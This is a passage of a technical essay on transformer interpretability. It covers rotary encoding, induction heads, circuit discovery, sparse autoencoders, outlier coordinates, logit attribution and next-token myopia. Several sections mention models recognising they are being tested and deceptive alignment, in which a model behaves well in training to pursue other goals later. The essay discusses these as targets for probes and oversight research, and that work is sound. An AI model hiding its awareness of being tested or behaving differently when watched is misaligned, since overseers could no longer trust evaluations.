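| 1 token | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 tokens | −0.42 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 tokens | −0.99 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 tokens | 0.96 | −0.28 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At the fast speed, the head scores "bear" higher at one distance and "keep" higher at another, so no single table describes it. At the slow speed, one table is accurate for hundreds of tokens. The scores take 10,000 tokens to reach the values in the first row of the fast columns.

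Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix, where they mention the "distorted QK matrices" of rotary encoding. How serious it is for a real head depends on which pairs the head uses. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each. They measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys, because a pair with short vectors can't change the score much. The slowest pairs were the longest in every layer, so a fixed table should be a reasonable approximation for many heads over short distances.

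A table of token pairs would fail badly for other heads. Two heads in Gemma's first layer rely mostly on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions. One always attends to the current token and the other to the previous one. A third head attends to an apostrophe only if it is the previous token, and otherwise attends to the start token. The table could show that this head attends to apostrophes, but not that the apostrophe must be the previous token.

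Position can also distinguish heads that seem to do the same job. Researchers had identified three first-layer heads in GPT-2 small as duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. *Positional kernels of attention heads* shows that two of them strongly favor nearby copies, while the third attends almost equally to copies anywhere in the text. The two local heads were more active than the third in the circuit that picks the right name.

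### Does rotary encoding make attention fade with distance?

Many researchers believe that rotary encoding is useful because it weakens attention between tokens as they get further apart. The paper that introduced the method gave this as a reason for its design. Others later justified raising θ to 500,000, as in Llama 3, by arguing that attention would then fade more slowly over long texts.

The argument relies on the simplifying assumption that the query and the key are the same constant vector. All the pairs then line up at distance zero and fall out of alignment as the distance grows, so the score tends to drop. But when the query and key differ, pairs can start misaligned and rotate into alignment. In the example above, the fast score for "bear" rises as the distance grows from one token to two.

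Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query q and any distance r, some key receives the most attention at exactly that distance. The proof is short. If the key is R^r q, the score becomes

qᵀ R^((j−i)+r) q

which is largest when the key is r tokens back, because the two rotations then cancel. They also prove that if queries and keys are independent random vectors from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. In a simulation, scores decayed for vectors of ones but not for random vectors.

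This refutes the claim that rotary encoding forces attention to fade with distance. Trained models may still attend mostly to nearby words, because those are often the most relevant. Barbero and colleagues conclude only that decay is unlikely to be the main reason rotary encoding works.

Their own explanation is that fast pairs let a head pick out an exact position, while slow pairs carry information about meaning. They prove that a head without any position encoding can't reliably attend to the previous token, because in a text that repeats one token, it can't distinguish between earlier positions. If the omission of position is taken literally, the 2021 equations describe such a head, so they would rule out the previous-token head that the standard induction mechanism depends on.

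If slow pairs carry meaning, rotating them should be unnecessary. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with different encodings. These are the perplexities on held-out text:

| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Rotary, θ = 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Rotary, θ = 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
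| Rotary, slowest quarter of pairs left unrotated | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Rotary, fastest quarter of pairs left unrotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |

Barbero and colleagues found that leaving the slowest pairs unrotated did no harm, as their explanation predicts. The improvement was tiny, though, especially on FlanV2, and the texts were at most about 8,000 tokens long, a distance over which the slowest pair turns by less than a radian. The researchers expect a larger benefit on longer texts but lacked the resources to check.

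### A second way to build an induction head

In the standard induction mechanism, a previous-token head labels each position with the token before it, and the induction head searches for a matching label. If position vectors are in the residual stream, a network can instead calculate where to look. Exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread have students build this version by hand. For the text "red fox ran red", it works like this:

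1. At the last "red", in position 4, a first head looks for an earlier token with the same content and finds position 1.
2. It copies the position vector from there, so the residual stream at position 4 now contains the information "position 1".
3. A second head shifts this forward by one to form its query, attends to position 2 and copies "fox".

The shift is easy if position n has the code (cos αn, sin αn), because rotating this vector by α gives the code for n + 1. Elhage and colleagues call the method pointer arithmetic. It changes the induction head's query instead of its keys, and it needs a duplicate-token head instead of a previous-token head.

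Both versions end with a head attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The usual induction score measures this attention, so it can't distinguish them. A researcher who assumed the standard version would look for a previous-token head and could miss the head that mattered.

The 2021 networks couldn't use pointer arithmetic because their heads had no position vectors to copy. Models with rotary encoding lack these vectors too. Pointer arithmetic may still be possible without them. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can in principle work out positions just from the fact that each token sees only earlier ones, but they doubt that the proof means much in practice.

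Whether GPT-2 uses pointer arithmetic is unclear. *Induction heads*, an illustrated tutorial, says that induction heads that use pointer arithmetic seem to form less easily than the standard kind, and attributes much of this to architecture, but this is a general remark, not a measurement on GPT-2. *Positional kernels of attention heads* suggests that the duplicate-token head with the long reach may supply later induction heads in GPT-2 small. This would fit pointer arithmetic, but it is a guess. A direct test would be to alter the position information that this head copies and see whether an induction head's attention moves accordingly.

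The omission is unlikely to have misled anyone, because Elhage and colleagues mention the second algorithm in a footnote and an appendix, and the exercises teach it before the standard one.

### Circuits averaged over positions

Researchers who found circuits by hand usually recorded which position each head worked at. Automatic methods often drop this information. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores every connection, or edge, between two components using the gradient estimate from attribution patching. It then adds up each edge's scores over all positions and keeps the edges with the highest totals.

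*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that adding up an edge's scores across positions can go wrong. Scores with opposite signs can cancel, so an edge with +10 at one position and −9 at another gets a total of 1. Many small scores can also add up. An edge that scores 1 at each of 12 positions gets a total of 12 and outranks an edge that scores 10 at the only position where it matters.

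They measured both effects on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small. For each effect, they ranked the edges with one method that is subject to it and one that isn't, then counted how many of the top edges differed. As a control, they compared rankings from the same method on different subsets of the data.

| Edges compared | Differ because of cancellation | Control | Differ because of accumulation | Control |
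|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

About one in six of the most important edges changes. This is a substantial error if the aim is to list the parts responsible for a behavior, though most of the list stays the same.

The remedy is to score each edge separately at each position, including edges that run between positions through a head's queries, keys and values. This is simple when all the prompts have the same length. When the lengths differ, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can divide the prompts this way.

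They tested the method on three tasks, with 500 prompts for finding each circuit and 500 for evaluating it:

- The name-choosing task, in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.
- Completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, in GPT-2 small only. Llama-3-8B splits years into three digits and one, and got none of these right.
- Deciding whom "she" refers to in sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", in Llama-3-8B. The model gave the stereotyped wrong answer 64.8% of the time, and the researchers looked for the components behind these errors.

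To evaluate a circuit, the researchers disabled every edge outside it and checked how often the model's next token stayed the same. In all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high agreement while being much smaller than ordinary ones. On the task with years, position-aware circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar agreement.

Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position, so an edge that matters at only one position in a 12-token prompt counts about 12 times. Counting alone can't explain a difference of several orders of magnitude, and the extra copies are a real flaw in a circuit that is supposed to contain only the necessary parts.

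The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the name-choosing prompts into two datasets by which name came first. This difficulty with varied prompts probably explains why automatic methods summed over positions. The 2021 equations are a less likely cause, since the people who found circuits by hand had learned from the same framework and still kept positions separate.

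### Autoencoders on texts longer than their training texts

A sparse autoencoder processes one internal vector at a time and has no separate input for the vector's position in the text. In GPT-2, the vector itself contains position information, so if an autoencoder is trained on short texts, its training data contains no vectors from later positions.

This caused a puzzling disagreement in February 2024. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released 12 autoencoders with about 25,000 features each, trained on texts of 128 tokens. When their output replaced the model's vectors in one layer, the loss rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. In the comments, Sam Marks, who had trained similar autoencoders on Pythia models, reported far higher losses for two of the layers and said there was a 50% chance that the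 bug was his.

Bloom and Marks considered possible causes, including padding tokens, a different dataset, vectors from the wrong place in the model and the handling of a bias. Marks found that Bloom had forgotten to subtract the mean when calculating how much variance the autoencoders explained, but correcting this barely changed the figures. Logan Riggs then found that the difference came from text length. Bloom had tested on texts of 128 tokens and Marks on texts of any length. When Marks also stopped at 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results.

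Both sets of measurements were therefore correct, but a good score at 128 tokens did not imply a good score on longer texts. Marks warned that people who used the autoencoders on ordinary inputs would quickly run into trouble. He suggested reporting the loss at both the training length and arbitrary lengths.

Marks had also trained his own autoencoders on texts of at most 128 tokens, but they did not break down on longer ones. He suggested that this might be because Pythia uses rotary encoding, which keeps position vectors out of the residual stream, or because his training texts varied in length. Another commenter thought the failure required both learned position vectors and short training texts. Nobody in the discussion tested the two factors separately.

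A later test of Bloom's autoencoders on texts of 1,024 tokens confirmed the pattern. Reconstruction was good up to position 128 and then deteriorated sharply, most of all in the early layers, while the last layers held up until about position 200. The residual stream vectors were about the same length at late positions, so their size can't be the reason. The tester thought unfamiliar position vectors explained most of the error at the first layer, where the input is just a token embedding plus a position vector. The tester doubted that this explained the error at later layers, where the residual stream vectors are about ten times as long and the position vector is only a small part of them.

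Readers disagreed about what this means for safety. One argued that autoencoders that fail on slightly unfamiliar inputs will be unreliable for catching a model that behaves well in testing and becomes harmful later. Another replied that a model can behave in unfamiliar ways without producing unfamiliar internal vectors. The length effect only partly supports the first reader, because it involves one specific, avoidable kind of unfamiliarity.

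Users can easily avoid the problem if they know the context length an autoencoder was trained on. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features, lists a context size of 64 tokens for an autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 small in 2024. Anyone who applies it to longer texts should first check how accurately it reconstructs the model's activations.

### Position in probes and steering vectors

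A probe can also succeed by detecting position, if the property it predicts is more common at some positions than at others. Suppose a property holds for 80% of vectors in the first half of a text and 20% in the second. A probe that detects only which half a vector came from will have an AUROC of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, counting ties as half.

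*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal vectors from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the paper compares each probe with two controls. The first learns random labels that are the same for every vector at a given position, which it can do only by detecting position. The second learns the real labels after they are shuffled within each position, so it can learn only each position's success rate. A probe must beat the second control to show that it can separate successes from failures at the same position.

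Other recent work uses simpler checks. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) scores a reasoning step's position alone in the same way as it scores a measure based on internal vectors. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for signs that a model recognizes a test, compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) trains one probe to find an item's place in a list and another to find which object is in a box. It shuffles the objects between prompts so that the second probe's label is unrelated to position.

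Steering vectors can have the same problem. Researchers often make one by averaging internal vectors over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. They then add the result to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. In GPT-2, if all prompts in one set have 20 tokens and all those in the other have 10, the difference at the last token includes p_20 − p_10, so adding the steering vector would also change the model's position information. Rotary encoding removes this term, but prompts of different lengths may still differ in other ways that affect the averages.

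A probe's result also depends on the position it reads. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes at several positions in a model's output. The best one had a median AUROC across four benchmarks of 0.661 just before the model began its reasoning and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning. At later positions, scores fell to near chance on two benchmarks, but one probe reached 0.86 on another benchmark a few tokens into the response.

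*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies its probe to the last token of the prompt by default. In five of its six models, the probe separates tests from ordinary use best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it works only in the first few layers and is near chance in the rest, so the paper also reports an average over all the prompt's tokens. A safety team that relied on the last token alone could wrongly conclude that this model's later layers contain no sign of whether it is being tested.

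## The residual stream as neutral, additive memory

Researchers who use probes and steering vectors assume that directions in the residual stream carry information. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) states that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status and that whatever a layer writes there stays until another layer deletes it. Both statements are true of the equations but can mislead someone who studies a trained model.

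### Why rotating the stream changes nothing

Elhage and colleagues argue that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture encourages features to line up with single coordinates. Layers read from the stream through one matrix and write to it through another. Take any rotation R and change the weights like this:

- Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream (W_E, W_O, W_out) by R on the left.
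- Multiply every matrix that reads from it (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in, W_U) by Rᵀ on the right.

Every residual stream vector x then becomes Rx. An MLP layer that used to compute W_in x now computes W_in RᵀR x, which is equal because RᵀR is the identity. The model gives the same logits, although each coordinate of its residual stream is now a mixture of the old ones. The paper therefore advises against studying these coordinates as if they were neurons. Rotating the neurons in an MLP layer, by contrast, would change the output, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

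LayerNorm complicates the argument because its mean subtraction removes whatever lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and a rotation moves other content into that direction. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and a quarter turn then gives (1, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the mean then gives (−2, 2). The learned weights γ cause a similar problem by multiplying each coordinate by a different number. The division by σ causes no trouble on its own, because a rotation preserves length.

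The rotation argument holds exactly once a researcher has folded both steps into the neighbouring matrices. But folding happens after training, and during training γ gives each coordinate its own weight.

### Coordinates that stand out

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. This was unexpected, because a large feature that points in an arbitrary direction should be spread over all the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated this at Anthropic in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in a batch of 128 texts.

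Since that threshold is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a residual stream vector x with d entries, it is

kurtosis = (1/d) Σ (x_h − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

If features point in random directions, the entries of x should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A much higher value means some coordinates are special, though a value of 3 doesn't prove that none are. Suppose 1,279 entries come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the last entry is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, about 0.56 on each, and brings the kurtosis back to roughly 3. The real model's kurtosis was also far above 3 before a random rotation and almost exactly 3 after it.

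To find the cause, the researchers first replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has one learned scale for all coordinates. The model performed as well as before, but its tails were at least as heavy.

Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested another cause, rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model changed its loss of about 3.02 by less than a different random seed would. The researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers:

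- In one, all layers shared the same rotation. The residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations.
- In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. The kurtosis of the stream was again 3, and only slight tails appeared in the layers' inputs.

Both models learned as well as the original, so transformers don't need special coordinates to perform well. The outliers seem to develop when many layers work in the same coordinates. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the algorithm most developers use to adjust a model's weights during training, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah said they had not conclusively shown that it was responsible.

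### How training can break the symmetry

The rotation argument is about what a trained network computes. Every rotated version of a network has the same loss, so the loss doesn't favor any of them. But training follows one path through the possible weights, and that path can depend on the coordinates.

Plain gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so on the first step all weights move by about the same amount. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 1). SGD moves them along (3, 1), and Adam along (1, 1). Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, which turns the gradient into (1.41, 2.83). Adam moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is (1.41, 0) in the original ones, so the second weight doesn't move. SGD still moves along (3, 1) in the original coordinates.

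*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrates this with a related symmetry inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves every attention score unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on modular addition. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had rotated query and key matrices. With SGD, they continued to compute the same function except for rounding noise. With Adam, after one step, their logits differed about 10,000 times as much as those of a control pair that started with only a tiny random difference. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%.

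A variant of Adam that divides every weight's step by the same number kept the pairs together, so Adam's separate division for each weight breaks the symmetry. The experiment doesn't show that Adam produces outliers, and it didn't involve rotating the residual stream.

In 2024, two independent researchers tested for outliers directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The researchers considered this conclusive proof that Adam caused the outliers.

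### Adam is not the only cause

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, designed an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients at random, computes Adam's step and rotates the step back. They combined it with a modified softmax that lets a head's weights sum to less than one, as in gpt-oss but with b fixed at zero. These are the average kurtosis values for two models with 130 million parameters, neither of which had separate normalization weights for each coordinate:

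| Softmax and optimizer | GPT-2 design, first position | GPT-2 design, later positions | Llama 2 design, first position | Llama 2 design, later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Modified, Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Ordinary, OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Modified, OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outlier coordinates are unrelated. The GPT-2 results mostly fit this, since OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers at later positions. But in the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam had no effect on the outliers unless the softmax was also changed.

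Normalization weights also affect outliers. In shorter training runs on the GPT-2 design with both changes, the kurtosis was 3.0 when normalization had a single scale, but 380.9 when RMSNorm had a weight for each coordinate. This weakens Anthropic's 2023 conclusion that LayerNorm did not cause the outliers. In Anthropic's test, removing the separate weights made no difference, but the model was still trained with Adam. If either Adam or the weights can produce outliers, removing only one of them would leave the outliers in place, and neither would appear to be a cause.

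Results from a larger model are consistent with this. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters using Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 361.35 with Muon. It reached 0.04 only when they also used a single scale for normalization and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out outliers. That model still used Adam for the embeddings. It also had attention sinks, so sinks don't require outliers.

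Normalization itself contributes to outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found outliers with every type of normalization they tried, including one with no learned weights. They also designed a block that mostly does without normalization and trained it with a standard version of Adam. At 1.2 billion parameters, it matched the ordinary model's perplexity of 13.9, while a related kurtosis measure was up to 10,000 times lower, so Adam doesn't always produce large outliers.

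### What the outliers may be for

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that fixed coordinates have large values at nearly every token in Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss. They argue that models use these outliers to control normalization. Suppose a vector has 999 entries of size 1 and one of 30. RMSNorm divides them all by 1.38, which shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.73 and the outlier to 21.8. A small weight γ can then shrink the outlier much further. In one of their models, with 24.6 billion parameters, γ was close to 1 for most coordinates but as low as 0.004 for the outlier, which would reduce 21.8 to 0.09.

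This resembles the way confidence neurons work, except that it happens throughout the network. To test the idea, Qiu and colleagues capped the residual stream's values while training 2-billion-parameter models. A cap of 100 made training fail, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. These caps also limited the massive activations on special tokens. In a model with gated attention, which has mainly the fixed outliers, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. They also added a learned gate after each normalization step in that model, still training with Adam. This cut the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss.

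The two accounts are compatible. Rescaling explains why large values are useful, and Adam and the weights γ can explain why they fall on single coordinates. Rescaling alone would not favor single coordinates, because a large component in any direction would increase the divisor, and the next matrix could learn to ignore that direction.

### Reading coordinates and comparing vectors

The 2021 advice against reading single coordinates as if they were neurons is still mostly sound, but for a different reason. Some coordinates do stand out, yet the largest ones are large regardless of the input text, so they probably carry little information about it. A researcher who looks for meaning in the largest coordinate is likely to be studying a by-product of training or a way of controlling normalization.

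Outliers affect comparisons between vectors more seriously. Researchers often measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose two vectors like the one in the previous example have unrelated signs on their 999 ordinary entries but the same final entry of 30. Their cosine similarity is about 900/1,899, or 0.47, although they share only the outlier. Rotating both vectors doesn't help, because it leaves the angle between them unchanged.

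A better remedy is to subtract the average vector before comparing, or to compare the vectors after the next layer's normalization weights γ have reduced the outlier. The second option can be easy to miss in a folded model, because folding moves γ into the next matrix and leaves the outlier at full size in the normalized vector.

### When later heads erase what an earlier head wrote

In the second statement from 2021, information persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". Elhage and colleagues expected deletion, because the stream has limited room. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding MLP layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. The paper reports hints that some neurons and heads perform "memory management" by reading information from the stream and writing back its negative. For instance, some neurons have output weights that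 point almost opposite to their input weights. In a footnote, the researchers add that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

Deletion can make the results of direct logit attribution misleading. If an early head writes a vector c and later heads write −0.9c, only 0.1c is left. The method attributes all of c to the early head and −0.9c to the later heads. These attributions add up correctly, but taken separately they suggest that one head strongly supports a token and others strongly oppose it.

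Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with MLP layers that Nanda had trained for interpretability research. To track how much of a head's output b remains in a vector a, they computed the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

A ratio of 1 means that *b* is fully present, a ratio of 0 means that nothing is left along its direction, and a negative ratio means that *a* points the opposite way. On 300 random samples from the training data, the ratio for the output of one first-layer head, L0H2, stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer. It dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads added their outputs. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it.

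The heads could have been writing in that direction for an unrelated reason. To check, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the six heads' value inputs but left it in the residual stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads had mostly been responding to what L0H2 wrote.

On average, the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions. The researchers measured this at each position in 30 texts by comparing L0H2's credit for the logit difference with the credit for the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two were correlated at −0.70, with a slope of −0.61.

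Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts designed to make direct logit attribution give misleading results. They chose four tokens whose unembedding directions aligned with L0H2's output, including " bottom", and made each one the natural continuation of a prompt. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The method gave L0H2 substantial credit for preferring " bottom" to " top". But the credit hardly changed across 300 trials in which they replaced the head's input with unrelated text. The credit of four other heads that seemed important for these prompts changed greatly under the same test.

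The replacement test shows that L0H2 was not using the prompt to choose the word. The test alone can't rule out that the head gives " bottom" a constant boost that reaches the output, but the evidence of erasure makes a boost as large as the credit suggests unlikely.

Correcting for the normalization scale would not solve this problem, because the true direct effect also leaves out how later heads respond. Running the model again without L0H2 would leave the six heads with much less to erase, and their weaker erasure would show up as self-repair.

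The same caution applies to connections that researchers compute by multiplying weight matrices. A fourth-layer component that reads L0H2's output also reads the erasing heads' output, which cancels most of it. The matrix product describes one path correctly but greatly overstates the net effect.

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a head on varied prompts, especially prompts with different correct answers, because spurious credits may then average out. They also recommend using direct logit attribution alongside activation patching, which also captures indirect effects. The projection ratio can help researchers decide which heads need this check. If a head's output largely disappears before the last layer, a researcher should add the head's credit to that of the heads that erase its output before deciding what it contributes. The study covers one head in one small model, so it is unclear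 how often this matters.

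## The picture of a model that starts afresh at every token

The residual stream carries information up through the layers at one token position, so it is easy to assume that the information stays there. In a common picture, a language model reads the text, produces one token, discards all its computations, and starts again with the new token added to the text. This picture supports claims in alignment debates that training on next-token prediction makes a model short-sighted, and that a model's reports about its earlier internal states must be inventions because it has no access to them.

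### What passes from one token to the next

Suppose a model has three layers and the text consists of the tokens " Texas", "'s" and " capital". Let T0 be the embedding of " Texas", and let T1, T2 and T3 be the residual stream at that position after each layer. S0 to S3 and C0 to C3 are the same for the other two tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write each layer as a function of the layer below it, at the current position and all earlier ones. In this example, that means:

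| | " Texas" | "'s" | " capital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 reads | T0 | T0, S0 | T0, S0, C0 |
| Layer 2 reads | T1 | T1, S1 | T1, S1, C1 |
| Layer 3 reads | T2 | T2, S2 | T2, S2, C2 |
| The next-token prediction reads | T3 | S3 | C3 |

Layer 1 at "Texas" might retrieve the fact that Texas is an American state, which then becomes part of T1. Layer 1 at "capital" can't use this fact, because it reads only embeddings. But layer 2 reads T1 and can combine the fact with the word "capital".

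T3 appears only in the bottom row, so no later position can read what layer 3 computes at "Texas". That result can influence later positions only through the token the model generates next. In a prompt, where the next token is already there, it doesn't influence them at all.

Attention heads use these vectors as keys and values. In GPT-2 small, each position has 768 numbers for keys and 768 for values in each of the 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,257 conveys at most 15.6 bits.

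Software usually stores the keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This saves time but adds no information. New tokens can't change anything at earlier positions, so a program that deleted the cache and reprocessed the whole text would get the same keys and values, apart from rounding. The text therefore determines the model's state, as the common picture implies, but that picture leaves out that the model can use the results of earlier computation, as well as the words, when it processes each new token.

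### How later tokens train earlier computation

Alignment researchers have discussed myopia, or short-sightedness, as a possible safeguard against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A model rewarded only for getting the next token right should have no reason to give up anything now for a later gain.

As janus argued in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), ordinary training does not work this way, because later positions attend to earlier ones. The training loss is a sum over positions, ℓ = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + ℓ_3 in the example. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θ_i. The gradient is then

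∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while those with j > i change the computation there to improve a later prediction. For instance, ℓ_3 depends on C3, which layer 3 computes partly from T2. Training therefore adjusts the weights that produced T2 to make T2 more useful at "capital", whether or not this helps to predict the token after "Texas". A real model uses the same weights at every position, so these terms add up to a single update.

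In the LessWrong post *simulator framing and confusions about llms*, Beth recalls thinking that everything a model computes at a position serves only the prediction there, and calls this "something I got wrong for a while". A commenter gives the previous-token head as a counterexample. Knowing the previous token is of little use at the head's own position, but an induction head uses that information at a later position.

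When two continuations are equally likely, however, a model gains nothing in training by favoring the one that would make the rest of the text easier to predict, because the training text is fixed and the model's choice doesn't change what comes next. janus calls this consequence-blindness, and notes that it no longer fully holds when the training data includes text written by models.

Beth was unsure whether anyone else had made the mistake, and a commenter replied that people do believe variants of it. janus also mentions confusion on this point without naming anyone. The evidence for this misreading is these reports and one person's admission of having made it.

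### How much models prepare for later tokens

The gradient terms show that training can favor preparation, but not how much preparation models do. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In "pre-caching", a model computes something useless at the current position for possible use at a later one. In the "breadcrumbs" case, whatever helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. To tell these apart, the researchers trained models with the j > i terms removed, which leaves only breadcrumbs.

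They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer network computed the sine of each number as it arrived. It did so even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary network's error was 0.096, and the error of the network without the later terms was 1.10.

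The difference was much smaller for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2 small's architecture on sequences of 64 tokens and measured these losses:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| No gradient from later tokens | 3.40 |
| No gradient from later tokens, but uses an ordinary model's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

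Breadcrumbs alone provide 94% of the benefit that the model gets from earlier positions. The third row shows how well the model could predict the next token if it never had to prepare for later ones. The improvement is only 0.02, so a model of this size gives up very little next-token accuracy to prepare. janus had written that a model "can and will" sacrifice next-token accuracy for later accuracy, which is right in principle but suggests a larger effect.

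When Wu and colleagues retrained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, removing the later terms reduced performance more in larger models. Earlier, janus reported the same trend from informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gave no figures and warned readers not to treat the experiments as strong evidence.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53. Much of the difference from Wu and colleagues' result may come from a harsher restriction. Rofin and colleagues also kept later losses from training the matrices that produce keys and values for earlier tokens, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. Without gradients from later losses, their two-layer networks could not learn a task that requires something like induction, though the models trained on stories learned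 simple grammar about equally well with or without them.

Rofin and colleagues also point out that weight sharing alone can make a feature appear where it is useless. All positions use the same weights, so if a feature helps at one position, the model will tend to compute it at others too.

### Planned rhymes

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. They wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", but found that it did. The concept "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted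 "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

The researchers had guessed this but not published it as a claim, and their own experiment overturned it. The result doesn't show that the model sacrifices accuracy on the next token to plan ahead. A plan to end on "rabbit" also helps to predict "starving", so the next-token terms of the gradient could produce the plan on their own. The finding refutes the idea that a model computes nothing beyond the next token, but it is weaker evidence about what training rewards.

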